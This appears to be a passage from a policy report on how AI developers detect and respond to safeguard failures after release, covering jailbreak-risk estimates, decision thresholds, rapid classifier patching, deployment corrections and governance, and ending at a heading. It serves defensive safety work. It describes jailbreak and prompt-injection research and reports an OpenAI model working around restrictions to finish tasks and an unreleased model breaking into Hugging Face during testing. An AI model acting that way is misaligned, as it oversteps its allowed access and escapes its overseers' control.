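A developer can at least find out which guesses affect the decision. In the example, the success rate with no AI hardly matters. If it were 0.1% rather than 0.5%, the jailbreak would raise uplift from 90 to 190, and if it were 0.9%, from 10 to 110. Uplift crosses the threshold in both cases. The number of attempts matters much more. With 6 attempts a year instead of 10, uplift after the jailbreak would be only 90, and the safeguards would be sufficient. If the experts' estimate of the number of attempts could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, uplift after the jailbreak could be anywhere from 50 to 450, rather than 150.

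Developers can estimate changes in uplift more reliably than its level. The jailbreak triples uplift whatever the values of *a* and *D*, because both appear in the two estimates and cancel out in the ratio. A plan could therefore include a relative rule, for example that safeguards are insufficient whenever uplift doubles from its level at release. However, if the developer was too optimistic at release, this rule would carry the mistake forward.

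If staff make every input pessimistic to get an upper limit, the errors multiply. For example, setting three inputs each three times too high makes the estimate 27 times too high.

A simpler rule is no better founded. A developer that requires 200 hours of evasion time is also guessing how long attackers will persist, but nobody can challenge the guess because the developer hasn't written it down. Clymer and colleagues argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than no model, and that developers should be careful when the conclusion depends on the model's details. This seems right if it means that a result of 900 against a threshold of 100 justifies a finding, while a result of 110 doesn't settle much.

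### How much time the developer has

The worked example compares risk before the jailbreak with risk long afterwards. Clymer and colleagues simulate the time in between. In their simulation, novices begin attempts at random times, and a novice who is partway through an attempt when the jailbreak appears keeps their progress and continues at the rate of someone with an unrestricted assistant. Averaged over many runs, risk rises quickly and then levels off. With their settings, it takes three months to cross the threshold.

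A developer stays below the threshold if it meets a version of the earlier condition for test intervals:

detection time + decision time + repair time < time until risk crosses the threshold

Suppose the developer takes 35 days to learn of the jailbreak, 15 to decide what it means and 30 to repair the safeguards. The total is 80 days, which is less than the 90 available. If the developer instead takes 60 days to learn of the jailbreak, the total is 105, and risk stays above the threshold for about two weeks even though the decision and the repair take no longer than before.

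The one-month grace period begins when the developer identifies a problem, so it doesn't include the time taken to detect it. Clymer and colleagues word this starting point in two ways. In their outline, the month starts when the developer identifies risk that is increasing towards the threshold, but in the full safety case it starts when the developer identifies risk above the threshold. Only the first wording keeps risk below the threshold, because under the second, risk has already crossed it when the month starts. A plan should therefore compare the threshold with the risk forecast for the end of the grace period, not with today's estimate. In the simulation, a developer that forecasts correctly would see the problem by day 60.

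The month is a placeholder for however long a developer conservatively expects to need, so a company that took seven weeks in its last drill should use seven weeks instead. Clymer and colleagues also expect developers to respond as quickly as feasible, even while risk is below the threshold.

There are two reasons to leave a margin. First, the jailbreak in the simulation doesn't change how many people make an attempt, but a widely publicised one might. If attempts doubled to 20 a year, expected deaths after the jailbreak would be 400. The world without AI would still have 10 attempts and 50 expected deaths, so uplift would be 350 instead of 150. Second, a patch can't take back answers that people have already copied, so someone who got most of the instructions in the first month can keep working from them.

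A grace period of weeks is too long for the fast harms that Clymer and colleagues leave unsolved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much faster rule that the company has adopted for training and testing its own models. If its monitoring system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

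This rule covers internal work, and pausing a test run is much easier than interrupting a service with millions of customers. But it shows how a developer can respond to harms that happen quickly, by requiring staff to prove that nothing is wrong if they want an activity to continue.

### Acting before anyone is sure

Whether to require proof of danger or proof of safety depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the probability that the safeguards are insufficient. If the developer acts and the safeguards were fine, it pays the cost of a false alarm, such as lost sales and honest users who can't do their work. If it doesn't act and the safeguards were insufficient, the result is a miss, whose cost is the harm that action would have prevented. The expected costs are:

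- of acting: (1 − *q*) × *C*(false alarm)
- of not acting: *q* × *C*(miss)

Acting is better when *q* × *C*(miss) is greater than (1 − *q*) × *C*(false alarm). Rearranged, this gives the rule:

act when *q* > *C*(false alarm) / (*C*(false alarm) + *C*(miss))

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the developer should act when *q* is above 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when *q* is above 10%.

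Under this rule, a temporary restriction may need much less proof than a formal finding. The next table uses invented costs, which include harm to people at whatever value the developer is prepared to defend. In this example, a finding would lead to withdrawal, and without a finding the weakness would remain for about four months, until the next scheduled test.

| Action | *C*(false alarm) | *C*(miss) | Act when *q* exceeds |
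|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict pathogen questions for three weeks | $0.2 million | $9.8 million | 2% |
| Make a finding and withdraw the assistant | $40 million | $60 million | 40% |

If staff think there is a 15% chance that the safeguards are insufficient, they should restrict pathogen questions now and leave the assistant running, which gives them time to gather better evidence. Using the 40% threshold for both restriction and withdrawal would leave the weakness open, while using the 2% threshold for both would lead the developer to withdraw the assistant over almost any credible report.

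The second row also depends on what the developer would do after finding that safeguards are insufficient. If it could make a smaller correction than withdrawing the system, such as retraining a classifier, a false alarm would do less harm and staff could make the finding on weaker evidence. Staff may therefore make fewer findings under a plan that requires withdrawal after every one.

#### Updating the probability

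Test results change *q*, including results that don't settle the matter. Suppose staff start with *q* at 30%. They expect that experts would need 200 hours on average to break insufficient safeguards and 2,000 hours to break sufficient ones. New testers then search for 200 hours and find nothing. If success comes at a steady rate, the chance of this is e^(−1) ≈ 37% for insufficient safeguards and e^(−0.1) ≈ 90% for sufficient ones. By Bayes' rule:

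*q* = (0.30 × 0.37) / (0.30 × 0.37 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 15%

The search has halved the probability to 15%, which is still far above the 2% that is enough to justify the restriction. The testers would have to search for about 680 hours without success before the developer could lift it. A developer's plan can therefore include an objective test for when a temporary measure should end.

#### Whose costs count

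The company bears most of the cost of a false alarm, but most of the cost of a miss falls on people outside it. If the developer counted only a tenth of the $60 million cost of a miss in the table, its standard for withdrawal would be 40 / (40 + 6), or 87%, even with correct arithmetic. If the company writes down the costs before release, outsiders can see whether it has left out most of the harm.

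#### Statistical significance

Some standards for judging dangerous capabilities require much stronger evidence than this rule does. Uplift studies compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) turns the language of company policies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons into measurable criteria. One criterion is that uplift must be "material", meaning statistically significant and of meaningful size. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a less clear policy, in which one company uses "material uplift" as a threshold without saying how much uplift is material.

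Requiring statistical significance mainly protects against false alarms. Suppose 5 of 20 people with the model complete a dangerous task in a study, compared with 2 of 20 without it. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the study gives no good reason to believe the model is harmless. A developer can reasonably require a significant result before declaring a model dangerous, but it shouldn't leave a reported weakness unfixed just because the result wasn't significant.

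### When a premise fails

The risk estimate is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose an amateur takes an afternoon to find a way around the safeguards that the red team missed in a month. This contradicts the premise that testers are more capable than novices. The measured evasion times may then be far too long, so the estimate of 50 deaths a year is no longer reliable. The developer has lost its reason for believing that the system is safe, but it hasn't learned that the system is dangerous, because the true number could still be below 100.

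A sensible plan would treat this like an undecided assessment and set a deadline for the developer to support the same conclusion in another way. If the developer misses the deadline, it concludes that the safeguards are insufficient. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as it was before release.

The plan should distinguish a premise that has failed from one that is only in doubt. Safety engineers call a reason for doubting a claim a defeater, and a careful safety case lists its unresolved defeaters. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* advises against taking an unresolved defeater as evidence that the case will fail, because it only marks a point that needs more evidence or a better argument. If every unresolved defeater counted as a failure, developers would have a reason to stop listing them.

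Premises can also fail when nothing about the model has changed. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they answer this premise with two accidents:

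- In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems.
- In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

Neither the CrowdStrike accident nor the Knight Capital accident required anyone to hide anything. CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because the reviewers define severe financial harm as losses above $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. Both accidents happened before DeepMind published its case, so the premise was already weak at publication, but outsiders had to point this out.

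The reviewers also criticise the case for not explaining how long it would remain valid. The argument relies on the absence of certain capabilities, and AI companies are actively trying to build some of them, such as situational awareness. The reviewers recommend that a safety case state which observed behaviour would invalidate it. A developer that does this will have defined some of its triggers for action before new evidence appears.

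#### Keeping the argument up to date

Researchers have only begun to work out how developers should maintain a safety case after release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) listed when and how to update a safety case among the questions that needed research. Later that year, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues) proposed a method and demonstrated it on a safety case about cyberattacks. The method connects claims in the safety case to live measurements, known as safety performance indicators, and partly automates revising the case, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

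For example, a developer might claim that users almost never get prohibited help with pathogens. The indicator could be the number of confirmed cases each month, with an upper limit of three. If the number exceeds three, staff know which claim is in doubt and which conclusions depend on it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) applies such indicators to the assumptions behind an argument as well, which matters because people tend to forget assumptions once they have written them down. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that future work could use such measurements to update the probability that a claim is true, as the calculation above does for *q*.

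Lee and colleagues offer a template for systems that keep changing. After each update, the developer argues that:

- it followed a formal procedure for making changes
- the new version shows no statistically significant decline from the old one
- its indicators remain within limits that it set in advance
- its records show that someone checked and approved the revised case

Suppose one of 50 known attacks worked before an update and four of 50 work afterwards. The success rate has quadrupled, but with so few attacks the change isn't statistically significant, so the update would pass the test for a decline. It would be safer to require evidence that any decline is smaller than a stated amount. Lee and colleagues use a rule like this elsewhere in the same paper to compare an AI system with the human process it replaces.

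Indicators can't cover everything. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) examines objections to its own approach, including the possibility that no set of indicators can adequately detect when the safety case for a complex system in an open environment is no longer valid. This is a particular problem for AI safeguards because attackers look for methods that the developer isn't measuring. The researcher's email about pathogens would probably not have changed any indicator, so a developer also needs people to read such reports and ask which claims they contradict.

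Staff may also update the safety case without changing the system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that safety engineers have long worried about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. They argue that a safety case should guide decisions from early development until the system's retirement, and that work on advanced AI has focused too much on release.

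A response plan gives a company new opportunities for paper safety, meaning safety that exists only in its documents. When a jailbreak disproves a premise of the safety argument, a good writer can usually find another premise that leads to the same conclusion. If a red team proves weaker than some novices, for instance, the developer might argue instead that novices lack laboratory skills. That may be true, but the developer didn't need this argument until the old one failed, and probably hasn't tested it as thoroughly. The plan can require staff to record the failed premise and the date before anyone drafts a replacement, and require someone who didn't write the new argument to look for evidence against it.

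## What should a developer do once safeguards are found insufficient?

Once safeguards are found insufficient, the developer has to correct them, but the best correction often takes too long given the danger. Retraining and testing a classifier can take weeks, whereas switching off a feature takes minutes. A developer therefore usually needs two corrections, a crude one that works immediately and a better one that replaces it later. The table shows the whole sequence for the researcher's pathogen jailbreak.

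| Step | What the developer does | Record to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | Blocks the text, limits detailed pathogen questions to verified laboratories, and suspends suspicious accounts that used the text | The time of each change, and the products and partners it reached |
| Notify | Tells customers what has stopped working, and tells authorities and other developers about the jailbreak | Who was told what, and when |
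| Repair | Retrains the pathogen classifier | The weakness, its cause and the exact change |
| Test the repair | Has other people attack the new classifier | Every attack tried, the version tested and the results |
| Restore | Lifts the limits in stages | The evidence for each stage and the name of whoever approved it |
| Review | Works out why the red team missed the text | Each change to the tests, triggers and safety case, with an owner and a date |

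The steps overlap in practice. Staff can warn the authorities within the hour, and some laws set deadlines for this. But staff should keep the text out of any public notice until they have blocked it. Investigators can later use the times in the first record to work out which users could have got answers before the block.

Containment can also come too late. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives the example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Closing the account may be enough if the developer acts early. If the user has already circulated the design, the developer can't contain that incident, but it can still restrict access to the model to prevent others from doing the same. Investigators occasionally have a reason to wait, since an attacker who doesn't know they have been noticed may reveal their identity and aims. Waiting is risky when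 each further answer from the model could be dangerous.

### Four stages, from preparation to recovery

O'Brien, Ee and Williams wrote their framework for IAPS, adapting US guidance on computer security incidents. It has four stages:

1. Preparation. The developer works out what could go wrong, sets triggers, builds the controls and assigns roles. It also agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable.
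2. Monitoring and analysis. Staff collect evidence, sort real problems from false alarms and pass serious cases upwards.
3. Execution. The developer alerts the authorities and industry partners, judges the severity, contains the problem and begins to fix its cause.
4. Recovery and follow-up. The developer decides whether it can safely restore the model, compensates customers where appropriate, and looks for the root cause.

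The six steps in the table all belong to the last two stages, but how fast a developer can carry them out depends on the first stage. In one of the framework's examples, evidence emerges that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers on an approved list, and moves everyone else to the previous generation. This is possible only if the list already exists and the older model is ready to take the traffic.

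China developed a similar scheme from its general system for disasters and epidemics. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe September 2025 guidelines that apply this system to generative AI services. The guidelines also have four stages (prevention, early warning, emergency response and rebuilding), and they define four levels of severity. Both schemes call for much of the work to be done before an emergency, though Zhang and colleagues consider China's preparations for catastrophic risks underdeveloped.

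### Choosing a correction

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into five groups, which a developer can combine. The speeds and costs below are rough estimates that assume the developer built the controls in advance.

| Correction | Speed | Cost to users | Threats it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on users: block some accounts, or admit only approved ones | Minutes | Almost none if the developer blocks a few attackers; severe for anyone missing from an approved list | Known attackers; with an approved list, a jailbreak that anyone can use |
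| Limits on frequency: cap requests, users or connected applications | Minutes | Delays for heavy users; some automated products stop working | Harm that needs volume, such as mass disinformation |
| Limits on capabilities or features: filter answers, turn off fine-tuning, shorten the context window | Minutes for a switch; days or weeks for retraining | Refusals on one subject, or the loss of one feature | Danger confined to one subject or feature |
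| Limits on uses: forbid high-stakes applications, or disconnect the model from outside tools | Minutes to disconnect tools; weeks to enforce a ban | Some customers lose the product entirely | Agents that can attack other systems; failures in critical services |
| Shutdown: withdraw the model, power it off or destroy it | Minutes to hours, and longer if partners host copies | Everyone loses access | Severe harm that narrower limits can't stop, or that has an unknown cause |

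Frequency limits are a poor fit for the pathogen case, because a novice may need only a few answers a day. They would work better against a group that runs thousands of automated requests an hour. A list of approved customers works against both threats, but only if those customers keep their accounts secure. In another example in *Deployment corrections*, a company rejects such a list because the attackers' own model is good enough at hacking to break into the approved accounts.

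Banning particular uses is slow because the developer first has to find out what its customers do with the model. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model is also slow, and may not last. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people may be able to restore "unlearned" capabilities with fairly modest effort, by training the model on a small set of examples.

Going back to an earlier version can be quick, as when OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day. But the earlier version may have the same weakness, so staff should try the jailbreak on it before switching. If they can't tell whether an older version is safe, they may have to withdraw several versions at once.

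### Rapid patching

Developers often repair a jailbroken system by using the jailbreak to train a classifier. The simplest method is to add the reported text to the training data, but the classifier may then learn to recognise only that text. To avoid this, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested using a language model to write many jailbreaks in the style of one successful example, each aimed at a different harmful request. They call this step proliferation.

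The experiment covered six jailbreaking strategies and three models, including GPT-4o. For each strategy, Peng, Michael and colleagues generated 1,000 imitations and used them in five kinds of defence, such as automatically written text filters and a retrained classifier that screens users' questions. They then attacked each defence with new examples of the same strategies and with variants it had not seen, such as requests in a different code from the one it had learned from.

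The retrained classifier did best. After training on a single example of each strategy, it reduced the share of attacks that succeeded by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for the variants. Training on the full set of imitations, rather than only the original examples, lowered the success rate across both kinds of attack from about 12% to about 1.3%. The text filters also stopped most repeats of a known strategy but were much less effective against variants.

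Refusals of harmless questions rose only slightly, but this test was rather easy because Peng and colleagues drew the harmless questions for training and testing from the same public collection. They acknowledge that the classifier may have partly adapted to it. A developer's customers might ask quite different questions.

#### How much a fast patch helps

Suppose attackers need 40 days to find a new jailbreak after each patch, and the developer needs 10 days to notice and block it. A working jailbreak then exists for 10 days out of every 50, or 20% of the time. The developer could reduce this to about 11% either by halving its response time to 5 days (5 / 45) or by strengthening its safeguards so that attackers need 80 days (10 / 90). This simple model assumes that attackers find jailbreaks one at a time.

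The harm from the exposure depends on the threat. Someone who needs a model's help for months will lose access repeatedly, but someone who needs one harmful answer only has to succeed once. Peng, Michael and colleagues say that relying on rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm. They also assume that the developer can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which earlier examples of monitoring showed is difficult.

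#### Attacks that keep changing

The 2024 experiment tested variants that its designers had chosen beforehand. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) examined how defences hold up as attacks change, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining a detector every week, with its own past judgements as labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, while it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless requests.

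Weekly retraining worked because most jailbreaks changed gradually. When an attack is completely new, the detector labels it harmless and is then retrained on that wrong label. Piet and colleagues added a second method, which separates a suspected jailbreak from the question attached to it and tries it with other harmful questions. If the model answers those too, the jailbreak is probably real. This method caught some new attacks that the detector had missed, but it raised more false alarms, so its results are better suited to human review than to automatic retraining.

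*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) also found that developers may be able to patch a safeguard quickly once they have seen an attack. Existing classifiers stopped as few as 12% of attacks of a kind they hadn't been trained on. An adaptive version stopped all of them after a median of two updates. However, neither this result nor the weekly retraining shows what happens when attackers study the patch and design their next attack to defeat it. Piet, Chow and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt in this way.

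*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) re-examined a defence called JBShield, whose original evaluation had reported that no attacks succeeded in certain settings. When the researchers designed an attack specifically against JBShield, up to 53.4% of attempts succeeded on a small open model. They then built a new defence and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. The strongest attack succeeded 7% of the time and needed 13 times as much computing. Attackers who adapt to a defence can therefore overturn a strong result, but they don't always succeed easily, and a developer can find out only by testing.

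Sometimes the weakness is in the design, and more training data won't remove it. Anthropic had used one classifier to check questions and another to check answers, so neither saw the whole exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found attacks that exploited this separation and replaced the pair with a classifier that reads each answer together with its question. Red teams found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the old design and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, about half the rate.

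The second figure is based on very few cases. If the new design were no better than the old, the red teams would find about 4 weaknesses in 226,000 attempts on average, and 2 or fewer about one time in five. Universal jailbreaks also took longer to find in the new design (100 hours, compared with an average of 27 in the old), but only one was found. The redesign probably helped, but this comparison doesn't establish by how much.

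OpenAI has built a similar cycle for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI system reads. In December 2025, after its automated red team discovered a new class of these attacks, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser with a retrained model and stronger surrounding safeguards. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), so it wants to find and fix new attacks quickly. Developers should therefore plan for a series of patches.

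### Testing the repair

A patch can pass a test because its developers trained it on the same attack that the test uses. OpenAI reports that it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks written by another of its models, GPT-Red, and that GPT-5.6 became highly resistant to GPT-Red's attacks. This shows that the training worked against GPT-Red, but developers need a separate attacker to test whether the resistance extends further.

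In the invented case, the developer could test its new pathogen classifier in five ways:

1. Repeat the researcher's text on the live system, with the original requests and new ones.
2. Try variants of the text that nobody used in training, written by people who didn't build the patch.
3. Give skilled testers a description of the patch and a fixed number of hours to get past it.
4. Replay older attacks, in case the new training has weakened a defence that used to work.
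5. Run the classifier on ordinary questions and count how many it would wrongly block.

The third test is the most demanding and the easiest to leave out. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an improved defence that blocked more of the attacks from earlier red-teaming than the version the red-teamers had faced. The paper warns that this result may not be fully representative, because the red-teamers had not targeted the improved version. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports Google DeepMind's tests with attacks that ignore the defence and with attacks that adapt to it. A developer that publishes only the first kind of result omits the more informative kind.

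For the fifth test, a developer can run the new classifier on live traffic without letting it block anything. Cunningham and colleagues did this with their final system, which flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for an earlier system. At 10 million exchanges a day, that would mean 5,000 flags instead of 38,000 refusals. Nearly all of the flags are probably false alarms, but staff should read a sample to make sure. They should also count flags separately for groups who ask about disease every day, such as biology teachers and nurses, because the rate for these groups can be high even when the overall rate is low.

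The developer should set the pass marks before the tests begin, because staff who have worked on a patch for three weeks may otherwise decide that whatever it achieved is good enough. The developer might require, for example, that fewer than 1% of the variants succeed, that no tester finds a universal jailbreak within 200 hours, and that the classifier wrongly blocks no more than 0.1% of questions from biology students.

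Someone other than the patch's author should run at least the second and third tests, because the author tends to think of attacks the patch already covers. Even a large bounty programme can miss jailbreaks that a few other people find. In one such programme, 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version of Anthropic's new classifiers produced no jailbreak that answered every test question in nearly full detail. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, although they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. O'Brien, Ee and Williams say that outside auditors and red teams should ideally be involved before a developer restores a withdrawn model, and that the bar should be extremely high if the model has proved capable of catastrophic failure.

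The developer should also test the repaired classifier inside the complete product. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testing each safeguard separately makes faults easier to locate, while testing them together can reveal faults that appear only in combination. For instance, a stricter classifier might send blocked questions to an older model that is still vulnerable to the jailbreak.

### OpenAI's internal pause

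One case shows most of the sequence in practice, although it concerns a model's own behaviour and not misuse by its users. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* disclosed that the company had paused staff access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model had sometimes worked around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed this behaviour.

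The company then made four changes. It turned the failures it had observed into tests, and trained the model to keep following its instructions during long tasks, because it had found that models got worse at remembering them. It let users see more of what the model was doing. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions, because a series of steps can break a rule even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to let the model continue.

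That last arrangement limits the disruption from false alarms, but the person deciding whether to restart may be impatient for the result. For the most serious alerts, a developer could require a second person to approve the restart.

To test the repair, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though OpenAI doesn't report what share, and it judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. The model doesn't behave identically each time, and OpenAI could not recreate the situations perfectly, so a run with no unwanted action might mean that the model never attempted one. Running each situation many times, with and without the new safeguards, would make the comparison more reliable.

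OpenAI restored only limited internal access. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. It had deliberately made the monitor cautious, and has been adjusting it to interrupt people less often. OpenAI could reasonably move faster than with a public product, because it knew every user and could pause access again immediately. But it ran the tests and judged the severity itself, so the evidence is weaker than an outside test would provide.

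A month later, OpenAI restored other internal work piece by piece. OpenAI explained in August that it had tightened its standards for developing models after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company brought back a more limited way for models to run code, assessed individual workloads before resuming them, and kept a significant number paused until it could move them to more secure environments.

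A public product can also return in stages. In the invented case, the developer might reopen pathogen questions to verified laboratories, then to 5% of users, then to everyone. The 5% stage would quickly show whether the new classifier annoys honest users. The developer would learn little about misuse from it, because if the whole service had 10 harmful conversations a day, that group would average only one every two days. The developer should therefore judge the safeguards' strength by the red team's results and use the early stages mainly to find unwanted side effects.

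### What stops developers from acting

#### Customers who depend on the model

Shutting down a model is easiest when few people rely on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. They worry that companies will hesitate more once hospitals, banks and emergency services have built a model into their work, since in some industries a sudden shutdown could itself cause deaths.

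The usual answer is to switch to a fallback, which may be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. The fallback needs enough capacity for the extra traffic, and customers need to have tried it beforehand, because instructions written for one model may not work on another. O'Brien, Ee and Williams propose that contracts require fallbacks for safety-critical uses. They add that in some areas it may be wiser to limit AI's role from the start than to depend on a backup.

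When a correction is likely to interrupt service, the developer should contact safety-critical customers first. Commercial customers need to know what has changed and when to expect more news, while a public notice and an email may be enough for individual subscribers. The developer can follow this order only if it keeps a current list of who uses the model for what.

Practice drills show whether these measures work. *Deployment corrections* describes a fictional emergency that begins between one and two in the morning, while the chief executive is asleep, and that staff don't diagnose until five. A useful drill would start at a similar hour and have staff block a test jailbreak, switch a willing customer to its fallback and restore the main model. The developer should time every step and use the results in its plan. If the plan allows two hours for moving customers to the older model and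 it takes nine in the drill, the developer needs to either lengthen the estimate or improve its tools.

#### Commercial pressure

A company that withdraws a model may lose sales, pay refunds and lose customers to a less careful competitor. Contracts can make this worse. A promise of 99.9% availability allows only about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month, so a three-day safety shutdown would far exceed the limit. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend agreeing on exceptions for extraordinary cases before the customer signs, so that the developer doesn't feel pressure to bring back a dangerous model. They also want developers to work out the cost of refunds in advance.

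Another of their suggestions comes from shipping, where owners share large losses through mutual insurance clubs. AI developers could create a similar fund to cover part of the cost when a member has to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict rules, since a company that expects compensation may take less care before release. It also wouldn't bring back customers who had left for good, so regulators or several developers acting together may have to provide the rest of the incentive to withdraw a model.

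#### Copies on other companies' clouds

A developer may license its model to cloud companies that run their own copies. When the developer patches its own service against a jailbreak, the jailbreak may still work on those copies. If the developer needs one hour to install a patch and the slowest company needs ten days, attackers have ten days to find that company's unpatched copy.

*Deployment corrections* advises developers to record where each copy runs and who holds the weights, and to make partners agree to carry out corrections. The agreement should include a deadline, and partners should take part in the drills. The developer may also need access to some of its partners' monitoring data, within privacy limits, because it can't search conversations it doesn't hold.

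#### Open-weight models

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't recall them, and users can remove a patch or keep the old version. O'Brien, Ee and Williams say their framework doesn't apply to such models, because most of its restrictions would be unenforceable. The developer can still repair its own hosted service, publish a safer version, ask websites to stop distributing the old one, and warn the people who would have to deal with an attack. None of this affects copies that malicious users have already downloaded.

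Cloud providers could help a little. Most large-scale AI services run on their computers, so they might find a dangerous deployment, shut it down and identify the customer. This would help most against operations that need a lot of computing, such as a mass disinformation campaign. It would do little to stop a novice who asks an open model a few questions about pathogens a day on a private machine.

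For open-weight models, the developer has to do most of the work on safeguards before publishing the weights. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that users can supply the missing knowledge later. It can also offer the model through its own service for several months first, when it can still withdraw the model. If someone finds a serious jailbreak in that period, the developer can repair the model or decide not to publish the weights.

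## Who decides, and what have companies committed to?

The developer in the invented case could block the researcher's text within minutes, but only if someone on duty has the authority to order it. A response plan therefore has to assign powers as well as set triggers. The table suggests who might hold the five most important powers.

| Power | Who might hold it | Limit on the power |
|---|---|---|
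| Receive evidence | A staffed desk that takes reports from researchers, users and the company's own monitoring team | It logs every report and can't close a serious one by itself |
| Order an additional assessment | The head of safety testing or a deputy | They must order one when a trigger is met, and need nobody's permission to order others |
| Restrict the product at once | Any one of several managers on call | They can impose a restriction but not lift it |
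| Make a finding of insufficiency | A small panel that doesn't report to the product team | It decides by a deadline and gives written reasons |
| Overrule the panel | The chief executive | They give the board written reasons within a day |

A single manager can impose a restriction because getting several to agree takes time. Suppose three managers are on call, and each answers the phone within an hour 70% of the time. The company can act within the hour 97% of the time if any one of them can decide (1 − 0.3³), but only 34% of the time if all three have to agree (0.7³).

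Letting any manager act alone also causes more false alarms. If each of the three managers would wrongly order a restriction in 2% of cases, and they make their mistakes independently, at least one would do so in about 6%. The company can tolerate that rate for a narrow block that the panel reviews the next morning, but probably not for withdrawing the whole assistant. The plan should therefore require more people to agree to a withdrawal.

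Someone also needs the power to overrule the panel, which may be wrong about a model that hospitals use. But if the chief executive can do this quietly, the panel is only advisory. Requiring the chief executive to explain the decision to the board makes overruling the panel harder and leaves a record for investigators.

### Why builders and sellers shouldn't decide alone

The engineers who built a safeguard know it best, and the panel needs them to explain how the jailbreak got through. But they may judge the new attack by the assumptions behind their own design, and they may be too confident that a quick patch will work, especially if they would otherwise have to admit that a year's work has failed.

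A developer that underestimates a model may leave off the monitoring that might have corrected the estimate. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own account, the company wasn't running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

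The product team has a different bias, because a false alarm costs it sales. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California alleges that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Whether or not the allegation is true, any company that lets its sales staff judge its safeguards invites the same suspicion, even when they judge correctly.

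OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside evaluators access to internal models, monitoring systems and staff. Such access lets outsiders check a decision but doesn't by itself give them a say in it. A small developer that can't find three people independent of the product could go further by giving an outside expert a seat on its panel.

### What the published frameworks cover

Many of the largest developers describe their rules in a frontier safety framework, a published policy on severe risks from the company's most capable models. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. These conditions mostly concern a model that becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready, not one whose safeguards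 fail after release.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the same twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their results suggest that companies describe the decision to launch much better than the decision to reverse a launch. Ten of the twelve score at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model. But Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft each score 10% or less on procedures for escalating a problem.

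#### OpenAI

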